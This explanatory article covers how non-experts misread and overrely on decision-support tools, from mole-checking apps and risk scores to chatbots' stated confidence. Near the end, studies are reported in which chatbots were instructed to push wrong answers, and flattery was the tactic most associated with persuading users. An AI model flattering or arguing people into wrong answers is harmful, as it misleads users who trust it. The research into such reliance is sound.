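# Overreliance and misinterpretation when non-experts use AI decision-support tools

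## What decision-support tools do and how their use goes wrong

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person a score, a flag, a recommendation or a written answer and leaves the decision to that person. Doctors, judges and teachers use such tools at work, and patients and students use them at home, often with no professional nearby. The tools are frequently right, sometimes more often than the people who consult them, but all of them make errors, and their outputs are easy to misinterpret. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have been writing about these problems since the early 1980s. Their early subjects were mostly plant operators and pilots, who knew their jobs well. Many of today's users lack training in the subject, the tool, or both.

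Checking a mole with a phone app shows most of what can go wrong with decision-support tools. SkinVision, a Dutch company, offers such an app for laypeople. The user photographs a spot, ticks any symptoms, receives an indication of risk with advice, and decides what to do next. According to SkinVision's *Instructions for Use* (2026), the app advises users with a high-risk result to see a doctor, preferably within four weeks. It advises those with a low-risk result and no symptoms to check the skin again within three months.

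A SkinVision user can misread the app's verdict. According to the company, "high risk" means that certain elements of the photo match those of skin cancer images in its database, and this is "NOT" a diagnosis (the capitals are SkinVision's). A user may take it to mean that he probably has cancer. "Low risk" means only that the software found no such match in the photo. The app makes it easy to read more into these verdicts. It includes a questionnaire on medical history and skin type, so a user could reasonably assume that the verdict takes his mother's melanoma into account, but the answers have no effect on the algorithm. The app also stores photos of the same spot over months, but the algorithm does not compare them, even though SkinVision lists change among the warning signs of cancer.

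A user who reads the verdict correctly can still miss an error. SkinVision reports a sensitivity of over 90% (the share of cancers the app correctly identifies) and a specificity of 89% (the share of harmless spots for which it gives reassurance). So the app may miss nearly ten out of 100 cancers and will raise a false alarm over about eleven out of 100 harmless spots. The chance that a high-risk verdict is right also depends on how common cancer is among the spots people photograph. Different ratings for two photos of the same spot, taken in quick succession, can reveal an error, and SkinVision advises seeing a doctor when that happens, but a user who takes only one photo won't see the discrepancy. Some apps do much worse. Researchers at Northwestern Medicine tested ten of them on photos from nearly 200 patients, and none met the benchmarks for both identifying worrying lesions and ruling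 out harmless ones. One missed all 20 melanomas that biopsies had confirmed, according to ABC News' *Doctors warn about skin cancer detection app use* (2026).

Users can also apply a tool to cases it is not meant for. SkinVision advises against using its app on darker skin (types IV to VI on the scale dermatologists use), under a nail, near a scar, on the lips or through a tattoo, and rules out anyone under 18. The camera takes the picture automatically once the spot is in focus, detected and clear. None of these checks concerns the patient's age, so a father who photographs his ten-year-old's mole has to know the rule. Clinicians can make the same mistake with DERM, a skin cancer tool designed for them. Skin Analytics' *DERM Instructions for Use* (2026) excludes rashes, eczema, the monitoring of treatment and any lesion already biopsied. With a general chatbot, the user decides the purpose.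 In Spain, *Cada vez más personas enseñan sus lunares a una IA* (de la Torre, 2026) reported a dermatologist's warning to the growing number of people who show their moles to ChatGPT not to use it for diagnosis or to design a treatment.

People can also follow a tool too readily, letting its output settle a question they had some reason to doubt or check. This is a separate fault from missing an error, though the two often occur together. MDedge's *AI Skin Cancer Apps* reported that Marlies Wakkee's team at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam asked 50 patients who already wanted to see their GP about a skin lesion whether they would still go if the app rated it low risk. Half said they would stay at home. These were only stated intentions, and the team is now studying what people actually do. Staying at home would presumably be harmless for most of them, but they were ready to give up an appointment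 they had wanted because of an app's rating of one photo.

Anyone trying to fix these faults needs to distinguish between them, because clearer wording can correct a misreading but will not help a person see a melanoma that the software has missed.

### What the tools show and who decides

The outputs come in a handful of forms, and each leaves the person with a different piece of work.

- A score is a number, such as a rating from 1 to 10 of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The judge has to know what event the number predicts, over what period, and whether a 7 is a percentage, a rank or something else.
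- A category is often a score that somebody has cut into bands. Skin-checking software may compute a number between 0 and 1 for a lesion and show only "low", "medium" or "high". The user cannot see that his mole fell just short of the next band.
- A flag is on or off. A detector of AI-written text marks an essay or leaves it alone. Silence is an output too, and can be wrong.
- A ranked list, for instance of possible diagnoses or of possible matches for a face in a police photograph, always has something at the top, even when the right answer is nowhere on it.
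- A written answer can contain any of these along with reasons. It arrives in fluent prose whether or not the content is correct.

In every case a person makes the decision, at least formally. Skitka questioned this in the subtitle of *Automation*, a report to NASA on pilots' aids, which reads "decision aid or decision maker?" If the user accepts whatever appears on the screen, the software is in effect making the decision. There is often more than one decision. Someone with a mole decides whether to see a doctor, and the doctor decides whether to remove it. If the person doesn't go, the doctor's expertise is never used.

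### Domain novices and tool novices

A domain novice lacks knowledge of the subject. The owner of the mole, for example, could not tell a melanoma from a harmless spot with or without an app. A tool novice may know the subject thoroughly, but not how the tool works or what its output means. A judge with thirty years on the bench can be a tool novice when she uses a risk score. She may not know whether the score predicts a conviction or only an arrest, or whether it already counts the criminal record that she will also weigh herself. A dermatologist using DERM for the first time is a tool novice too. Most people who use a skin app are both domain novices and tool novices.

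The two kinds of ignorance call for different help. A good explanation of what the score measures can help the judge a lot, because she can then weigh the score against what she knows of the case. With an equally good explanation, the mole's owner would understand the tool's verdict but still lack the knowledge to check it, so he needs access to someone who can assess the mole.

The difference between expertise in a field and skill with a tool also matters to whoever approves the tool. Seniority in law is no evidence that judges can use a risk score well, though a court that buys one may find their seniority reassuring. The same applies to a school that gives an AI-text detector to its best English teacher.

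### Overreliance, underreliance and automation bias

Overreliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, as when a skin-check app rates a melanoma "low risk" and the user doesn't see a doctor. Underreliance means rejecting the output when it is right, as when the app correctly shows "high risk" and the user dismisses it. Appropriate reliance means accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones. This has little to do with a medium level of trust, since someone who accepts half of all outputs at random will both overrely and underrely.

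People can overrely on a tool without being foolish. MDedge reported that in a Dutch trial supported by SkinVision, 3.9% of people with free access to the app saw a doctor about a benign lesion within a year, compared with 2.6% of those without it. Some of the extra visits presumably followed a false high-risk rating. Those visits count as overreliance under the definition above, but seeing a doctor was sensible because the users had no way of knowing the rating was wrong.

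One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own. Writers do not always separate the two. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a brief from a research centre at Georgetown University, define automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on an automated system. They worry that it erodes users' ability to control the system in any meaningful way, so that keeping a human in the loop protects less than people hope.

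### Where the ideas come from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argued that engineers who think operators are unreliable automate what they can, then leave operators to do the tasks they could not work out how to automate, watch the machine, and step in when it fails. She pointed out that skills decay without use, so an operator who takes over after months of watching may be little better than a beginner, just when the process is behaving abnormally. She also noted that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

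Her most serious objection is that a plant installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, and then expects the operator to judge whether its decisions are acceptable. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. She also reported a concern that the operators of her day, who had once run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that later generations could not be expected to have. A layperson using a medical app likewise starts without the skills that come from having done the work unaided.

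In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley defined three terms that later researchers adopted. Misuse is overreliance on automation, disuse is neglecting or underusing it, and abuse is when designers or managers automate a function without regard for how this affects human performance. The term "misuse" is confusing because in ordinary speech it would cover the father photographing his child's mole. Parasuraman and Riley traced disuse largely to false alarms, which become more frequent when designers overlook how rare the condition they want to detect is. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse, so the user is not always to blame.

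*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives one example of overreliance and one of underuse. The navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army, also starts from the observation that people do both.

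The term automation bias comes from the work of Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who studied cockpit aids with NASA in the 1990s. Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person fails to notice a problem because the aid did not detect it. In a commission error, a person follows the aid's instruction without checking other information, or despite information that contradicts it. In one of her experiments, students flew a simulated aircraft while an aid announced events in one corner of the screen and gauges showed the true state in another. The experimenters told them that the gauges were always accurate and that the aid was not. Students made an omission error if they did nothing when a gauge went into the red but the aid gave no alert. They made a commission error if they pressed a button because the aid told them to, when the gauges showed no reason to press it.

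This set-up depends on the students' ability to read the gauges. A patient using an app to check a mole can notice an itch or a change in colour, but has little else to go on. He can therefore rely too much on the app without being biased towards it. The aviation research applies fairly well to a judge, who can check a tool's output against the case file, but less well to the patient.

A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), linked automation bias to complacency, which occurs when people with other tasks to do pay less attention to a running machine. The review concluded that attention was central to both, and found both in naive and expert participants. Knowing the subject therefore helps people recognise a wrong output only if they check it.

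Psychologists have since studied the opposite problem, algorithm aversion, which is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a human. People are often less forgiving of an algorithm's mistakes than of a person's, even when the algorithm makes fewer, and they tend to be warier of algorithms when the decision seems moral or personal. Other researchers have found a preference for the algorithm's advice, which they call algorithm appreciation. Because the results are mixed, people introducing a tool should not assume in advance that users will trust it too much or too little. Warning against blind trust could do harm if users were already ignoring good advice.

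### Why the user's competence matters when the tool is accurate

SkinVision states that its app has better sensitivity and specificity than self-assessment or general practitioners. It also tells users who doubt a result to consult a medical professional. This raises the same problem Bainbridge described in control rooms. If the tool is better than the person, it is unclear what the person's check can add.

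Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90 times out of 100, and a user reverses the answers he doubts. Because there are nine right answers for every wrong one, his reversals improve accuracy only if he is more than nine times as likely to reverse a wrong answer as a right one. If he reverses five of the ten wrong answers and five of the 90 right ones, accuracy stays at 90%. For a tool that is right in a share *a* of cases, the ratio has to exceed *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 99 at 99% accuracy. The more accurate the tool, the better its user has to be at telling its right answers from its wrong ones before his overrides help. This fits Bainbridge's remark that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

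That sum treats all errors as equal, but they seldom are. A missed melanoma does far more harm than a wasted appointment, so a person who sees a doctor on fairly weak evidence may be acting well even if he would score badly at checking the tool's output. The same reasoning does not excuse a judge who detains somebody because of a falsely high score, since unnecessary detention is itself a serious harm.

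A tool's accuracy does not protect the users whose cases it gets wrong. When SkinVision's app indicates a risk of cancer, a panel of dermatologists also checks the picture. The company describes no such routine review for pictures rated low risk, which include the cancers the app misses. Those errors are caught only if the user reports bleeding or itching, in which case the company sends a further recommendation within days, or notices in three months that the spot has grown.

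## How to read a score, a flag or a chatbot's answer

SkinVision's sensitivity and specificity measure how often its app is right about cancers and about harmless spots. The man with the mole can't tell from those two figures alone what his own result means, and a judge with a risk score has the same problem. Both need a few more facts, and it helps to ask for them in a fixed order.

### Five questions to ask of any output

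In September 2025, for example, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared an Apple Watch feature that alerts wearers to possible high blood pressure (hypertension).

1. What did the tool predict? The watch does not measure blood pressure. An optical sensor records patterns of blood flow, and software sends an alert if they suggest hypertension.
2. For whom? The feature is for people aged 22 or over who are not pregnant and have no diagnosis of hypertension.
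3. Over what period? The software analyses 30 days of data at a time, according to AAFP's *Smartwatch Screening for Hypertension*, a note from the American association of family doctors. An alert therefore concerns the past month, whereas other tools predict an event in the next year or two.
4. How often is such an output right? About 69% of people who get an alert have hypertension, MedTech Dive reported from an analysis in the medical journal JAMA.
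5. What does a missing flag mean? About 79% of people who get no alert are free of hypertension, so roughly one in five has it anyway.

The order matters because the last two answers depend on the first three. The 69% is an average for American adults who may use the feature, and the figure is different for nearly every group of them.

### How often a flag is right

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of the rest that it clears. The base rate is how common the condition is among the people on whom somebody uses the tool. The positive predictive value, which is what the person holding the result wants, is the share of flags that are right:

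positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

The top line counts the correct flags, and the bottom line counts all flags, correct and false. For the all-clear, the equivalent is the negative predictive value:

negative predictive value = (1 − base rate) × specificity ÷ [(1 − base rate) × specificity + base rate × (1 − sensitivity)]

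Counting people makes it easier to see what happens when a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on two groups of 1,000 people, one where 1% have the condition and one where 20% do.

| Out of 1,000 people | Base rate 1% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 10 | 200 |
| … and get a flag | 9 | 180 |
| … and get an all-clear | 1 | 20 |
| Do not have it | 990 | 800 |
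| … and get a flag | 99 | 80 |
| … and get an all-clear | 891 | 720 |
| Share of flags that are right | 9 of 108, or 8% | 180 of 260, or 69% |
| Share of all-clears that are right | 891 of 892, or 99.9% | 720 of 740, or 97% |

The tool is the same in every column. At a 1% base rate, there are so many healthy people that the tenth of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the nine real cases. As the base rate rises, a flag becomes more reliable but an all-clear becomes less reliable, going from one error in 892 to one in 37. The 99.9% figure for an all-clear at the 1% base rate is also less impressive than it looks, because 99% of these people were healthy to begin with.

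The watch shows the same pattern. Researchers applied its test results (41.2% sensitivity and 92.3% specificity) to a national health survey, and the University of Utah's *Can smartwatches guard against hypertension?* gives the resulting chances of hypertension by age. Among adults under 30, an alert raises the chance from 14% to 47%, and no alert lowers it to 10%. Among those aged 60 and over, an alert raises it from 45% to 81%, and no alert lowers it only to 34%. A 65-year-old who skips a blood pressure check because her watch has given no alert therefore still has about a one-in-three chance of having hypertension. These figures are modelled and assume that the watch works equally well at every age.

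When a tool looks for something very rare, most of its flags are likely to be wrong. *AI detectors are poor western blot classifiers* examined software that tries to spot AI-generated images of a common laboratory test. The paper calculated that if one image in 200 were fake, only about 1% of the best detector's flags would be right. The same calculation applies to detectors of AI-written text.

Whether a flag or its absence is more informative depends on the tool. DermaSensor is a handheld device that shines light on a skin lesion and shows a family doctor either "Investigate Further" or "Monitor". In its main trial, it had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of only 20.7%, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008*. Of the 1,579 lesions, 224 (14%) were malignant. These figures imply that "Investigate Further" raised the chance of cancer only from 14% to about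 17%, while "Monitor" lowered it to 3.4%, a figure the manufacturer also publishes. So a doctor learns little from "Investigate Further" and much more from "Monitor", whereas a young watch wearer learns more from an alert than from the lack of one.

The more often a device tests someone, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm at some point. A Japanese study, *Rates and predictors of hospital visits after “Possible AF” alerts*, followed 3,820 people with hypertension who used a home heart monitor for three months. The monitor showed 1,700 of them at least one notice of possible atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Physicians who read the traces confirmed it in 220, about 13% of those with a notice. If a test gives a false alarm 1% of the time and a healthy person takes it daily for 90 days, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%. This calculation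 treats each day's error as independent, which probably overstates the risk, since errors tend to recur in the same people. A buyer should therefore ask whether a specificity figure is per reading or per person.

Medical training does not reliably prevent these mistakes. Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026), in *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight problems of this kind, with all figures given as percentages. Depending on the problem, 65% to 93% of answers were wrong. The physicians did not score significantly better than the students, though senior physicians did better than junior ones. On a breast cancer problem with four options, 83.5% of participants chose wrongly, which is worse than random guessing. Participants tended to be confident in their wrong answers.

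Presenting information as counts of people makes a result easier to interpret. In *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, a trial with medical and psychology students, 36.2% of those given counts worked out the predictive value correctly, against 21.6% of those given the same information as odds. Nearly two thirds still got it wrong with counts, so whoever introduces a tool should calculate the predictive value once, using the base rate of the people who will use it, and give users the answer.

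### Common misreadings

A score of 9 out of 10 on a DermaSensor screen, shown alongside "Investigate Further", means that the lesion's signals closely resemble those of malignant lesions. A doctor could easily mistake it for a 90% chance of cancer, but in DermaSensor's own figures, only 39.6% of lesions that scored 8 to 10 were malignant. Higher scores do indicate a higher risk, since 5.9% of lesions that scored 1 to 3 were malignant. Other scores are ranks. A 7 on a court's risk scale may mean only that about six in ten people in a comparison group scored lower, which would be true even if almost nobody in the group was later arrested.

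Relative risk can mislead because it leaves out the starting risk. In 1995 British media and letters to doctors reported that newer contraceptive pills raised the risk of blood clots by 100%. *Words or numbers?*, a systematic review, reports that many women stopped taking the pills and that many unwanted pregnancies and abortions followed. The absolute increase was 0.014 percentage points, or about one extra case in 7,000 women.

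Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested both formats on readers of a real BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some read that eating mushrooms halved the risk, and others read that it cut the risk from 19 in 100 to 9 in 100. When asked for the higher risk, readers of the first version were typically out by 11 in 100, while the typical reader of the second remembered it exactly. The comparison is a little unfair, since the first group had to guess and the second only had to remember, but someone who reads "three times the average risk" on a screen also has to guess the average.

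Labels such as "high risk" don't show how often they are right, and this varies widely between tools. DermaSensor's warning was right about one time in six, while the watch's alert is right about seven times in ten. For software that looks for bleeding in brain scans, *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection* reported 50% to 61% among unselected emergency patients. A label also reflects somebody's decision about which error is worse. According to the FDA summary, DermaSensor's low specificity was acceptable because the benefit of finding a cancer outweighs the harm of an unnecessary referral.

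Overall accuracy is perhaps the most misleading figure. The tool in the table is 90% accurate in both columns, yet at a 1% base rate a person it flags has only an 8% chance of having the condition. Software that never flagged anyone would be useless but 99% accurate at that base rate. The 90% figure describes all cases together, while the person being assessed belongs to a smaller group, such as the people flagged, with its own error rate.

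Many tools highlight the features that pushed a score up. The highlights show only how the software reached the score, but people tend to read them as causes of the outcome. For example, software for predicting heart attacks might highlight "takes blood pressure tablets". The tablets lower the risk, but they raise the score because people who take them usually have high blood pressure. A patient who stopped taking them to improve his score would be harming himself.

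A proxy is something measurable that stands in for the thing people care about. Some tools predict re-arrest as a proxy for re-offending, but re-arrest leaves out crimes that the police never discover and includes arrests of innocent people. Likewise, software that predicts next year's medical bills as a proxy for medical need will underestimate the needs of sick people who can't get to a doctor. These errors remain even if a tool predicts the proxy perfectly.

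Lastly, people use tools on cases unlike those in the tests. DermaSensor is for patients aged 40 and over with lesions that a doctor already finds suspicious, and using it to screen ordinary moles would lower the base rate. Sensitivity and specificity can change too, although textbooks often treat them as fixed properties of a test and adjust only the base rate. During tuning, the DermaSensor algorithm's specificity was 20.6% on lesions that physicians had chosen to biopsy and 33.0% on lesions they had not. For some groups there is so little evidence that nobody knows how often the tool is right. The training data included only 11 entries for the two darkest skin types, out of more than 1,000 (the skin type was unknown for about a third). The FDA summary advises doctors to rely mainly on their own clinical concern when referring patients with darker skin.

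### Why a fluent answer is weak evidence

A chatbot's answer usually comes without any figure for how often such answers are right, so people judge it by how well it is written. *Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (2026) describes users treating grammatical, relevant and smooth text as reliable. Judging people this way makes some sense, because someone who knows nothing about tax law will usually stumble when explaining it.

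A flag from the 90%/90% tool is evidence because it turns up nine times as often in people with the condition as in people without it. Fluency is very weak evidence that a chatbot's answer is right, because nearly all its answers are fluent, including the wrong ones. One good answer is also weak evidence that the next will be good. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* describes research on how people generalise from what someone has shown they know, for instance by expecting a stickler for grammar to write good sentences. People generalise about language models in the same way, but a model can be excellent at one task and poor at a similar one.

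*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, by Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), is the best-known measurement of the problem. The researchers gave 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, along with a language model's answers, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from school to professional level, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers extracted the model's internal confidence, a probability that ordinary users never see, and compared it with the participants' estimates.

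In the first experiment, 122 participants saw the models' normal explanations. They generally overestimated how reliable the answers were and were bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC (also written AUROC) measures this second ability as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. The score is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect judgment. The models' internal confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78 and the participants scored 0.59 to 0.60, so very little of the models' useful information about their own errors reached the participants.

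In the second experiment, with 179 people, the researchers varied how sure the explanation sounded and how long it was. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors, with an AUC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for a bare statement such as "I am not sure the answer is [B]". When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates improved on both measures. Their own answers did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time in those cases. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the model on it.

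The size of the overestimate probably doesn't carry over to today's chatbots. The researchers picked questions across the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them, and all three models are now old. These facts don't explain the poor discrimination as well. Steyvers and his colleagues suggest two causes that could also apply to newer models. First, developers train models on human preferences, and people prefer longer, more detailed explanations. Second, once a model has produced an answer, the text that follows tends to support it.

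*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports a similar test with DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. High-school graduates judged eight answers, four of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of right answers and 53% of wrong ones (percentages calculated from the paper's figures). Those who also saw pages of reasoning accepted 76% of right answers but still accepted 55% of wrong ones. With 25 people in each group, a difference of a few points could be chance. The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, though these figures suggest that the reasoning helped a little, because acceptance rose more for right answers than for wrong ones.

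Results were better in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where explanations raised people's accuracy on law-school admission questions to 72.5%, from 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. But participants still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors. One likely reason for the better results is that a logic puzzle, unlike a physics problem, contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. An explanation's value depends on whether the reader can check its steps, not on how polished it is.

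### Whether to believe a chatbot's stated confidence

A user can ask a chatbot how confident it is in an answer, as a percentage. That percentage is useful if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that 80% of the answers the chatbot gives with 80% confidence are correct.

A language model's stated confidence is least reliable on hard questions, where users most need it. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models and found that their stated confidence averaged 88%, while only 79% of their answers were correct. The models were too sure on hard questions and not sure enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists also see in people. In the hardest version of one test, the models had to guess a person's age at death to within a year. They gave themselves a 34% chance of being right, when the true chance was under 10%. *Beyond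 Confidence* (2026) found much the same across 12 models. On a set of hard tasks, all were overconfident, by between 20 and 63 percentage points.

Newer models differ greatly in how reliable their stated confidence is. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, including some that nobody could answer without having been in a particular place on a particular day. It used the Brier score, which averages the squared distance between stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guessed at random among the four options and always claimed 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the random guesser. Gemini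 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small and recent model, scored 0.367 and gave nearly all its answers either about 25% confidence or more than 80%. This spread matters more than the researchers' point that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, because the top two scores are tied to three decimal places. With a spread this wide, experience with one chatbot's stated confidence is no guide to another's.

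A confidence score can also be well calibrated without helping the user decide which answers to check. A chatbot that is right three times in four and says it is "75% sure" of every answer is perfectly calibrated, but its user can't tell which answers are more likely to be wrong. The AUC measures how reliably confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports typical values of 0.70 to 0.85 on factual questions. In its example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers means also withholding more than half of the correct ones. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, found a similar AUC of 0.714 when they had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra forecast which open mathematical conjectures it could settle. Low confidence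 is a good reason to check an answer, but when the stakes are high, even a high-confidence answer should be checked.

How a user asks for a chatbot's confidence in an answer makes some difference. The rating is generally more informative if the chatbot gives it after answering. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6's forecasts of its success on mathematics problems scored 0.50, no better than chance, while its ratings after answering reached 0.79. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in their own response than in the identical response from a user, whether or not it was right. Presenting the answer as the user's reduced the overconfidence. A user could try this by pasting the answer into a new conversation and asking how likely it is to be correct.

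Some models report nearly the same confidence for every answer, so no method of interpreting the score will help. In one test in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), Gemma 4 31B gave its confidence as 100 in 98.6% of its valid responses. A user who gets 100 every time can ignore the number.

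## Why people accept wrong answers

A user who cannot judge an answer by its wording or stated confidence has to check it some other way, but often doesn't. Psychologists study this failure to check by secretly making an assistant give wrong answers and counting how many people follow them.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three such experiments with 1,372 people in total. Participants answered seven questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a wrong answer that comes to mind quickly. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants with access to a chatbot (GPT-4o) could consult it as much as they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong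 one to others, with a short explanation each time.

In the first experiment, people without the chatbot answered 45.8% of questions correctly. People with access to it answered 71.0% correctly when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong, a gain of about 25 percentage points and a loss of about 14. Access also raised average confidence from 65.3% to 77.0%, although the chatbot was wrong about half the time. People with access got about 51% right overall, so their confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 points for people without it.

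Published figures for how often people accepted wrong answers differ because they are percentages of different totals. Orland's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*, in Ars Technica, reported that people accepted faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time across more than 9,500 trials. That figure covers only the questions on which a participant opened the chat and the chat was wrong. Participants opened it on about half of the questions. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* quotes Shaw giving a figure of about 80% and correctly stating which cases it covers.

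| Wrong answers followed | Out of |
|---|---|
| 79.8% | First experiment: questions where the participant opened the chat and it was wrong |
| 74.6% with no time limit, 72.3% with one | Second experiment: the same |
| 80.0% normally, 57.7% with payment and feedback | Third experiment: the same |
| 73.2% | All three experiments together: the same |
| About 42% (calculated) | First experiment: all questions where the chatbot would have been wrong, opened or not |

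Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because people tend to reach the same wrong answers on their own. People without the chatbot got 54.2% of questions wrong, while those who had access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers got 68.5% wrong, so the wrong advice added about 14 errors per 100 questions.

### Checking takes effort

People seem to weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they stand to gain. In the five studies of *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), participants accepted more wrong outputs when the task was harder, and fewer when a right answer paid more or an explanation made the mistake easier to see.

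In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, a 30-second limit cut accuracy without the chatbot from 46.9% to 32.6%. The limit did not make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but those who rejected it were less likely to find the right answer themselves. How well people did under time pressure depended heavily on the chatbot's advice. Among those who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy was 71.3% when the advice was right and 12.1% when it was wrong.

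In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the control group. Their accuracy when the chatbot was wrong rose from 30.7% to 45.5%. But accuracy without the chatbot rose even more, from 42.4% to 64.2%, so motivated participants still did much worse with a wrong chatbot than with none. The same participants received both payment and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which of them helped.

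People also skip checks deliberately. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 12 regular users of generative AI described checking less when they were in a hurry, when little was at stake, or once the tool had done well for a while. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann et al., 2026) reports similar reasons from a survey by Google and the Ad Council, a US public-service advertising body. One respondent wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

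The survey reached 1,503 Americans in May 2025. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer about checking, 75% said they checked at least sometimes and 13% said always. This is consistent with the experiments, because someone who checks "sometimes" can still miss most errors, and only 25% mentioned comparing the output with another source.

### An early answer shapes what follows

Anchoring is the influence of a first suggestion on later judgement. A person who has seen an answer may look for reasons it is right instead of working the problem out, or may never form their own answer.

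*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) gives the clearest sign that advice displaces what people already know. In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer. They chose a language model and questions for which the advice was almost always wrong.

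Participants in the first experiment declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it. In a repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%. In the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, they were 35% and 1% when no money was at stake. Across the conditions without money at stake, people with AI answered 9.2% of questions correctly, compared with 27.5% for people without it. Since people with AI answered more questions but got fewer right, the advice must have replaced some answers they would otherwise have got right.

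People can accept a wrong answer from an AI even after committing to their own. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with a chatbot and answer those again. When people weren't told whether their answers were right, a chatbot that always argued for the wrong answer persuaded them 48% of the time.

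### Fluency feels like understanding

Following a clear explanation feels much like understanding the problem, so people don't feel the discomfort that would normally make them stop and think. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) describes chatbot users who were more confident even when their accuracy was low. Several considered the chatbot more reliable than a web search because its answers "sounded reasonable". As Marcoccia and colleagues point out, a web search might have turned up sources that disagreed, whereas a chatbot gives one answer. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) links displayed reasoning to the impression that the system knows more than the user and deserves deference.

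The effect of fluent wording is hard to separate from the effect of simply having an answer. Jones and colleagues found that a conversation persuaded people much more than a one-line hint giving the same answer, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with success. Yet the film advice came from a model instructed to answer briefly, and it still coincided with a rise in average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100. Marcoccia and colleagues say they cannot tell whether people trusted the AI, found it easier to commit once an answer was available, or were lulled by the wording.

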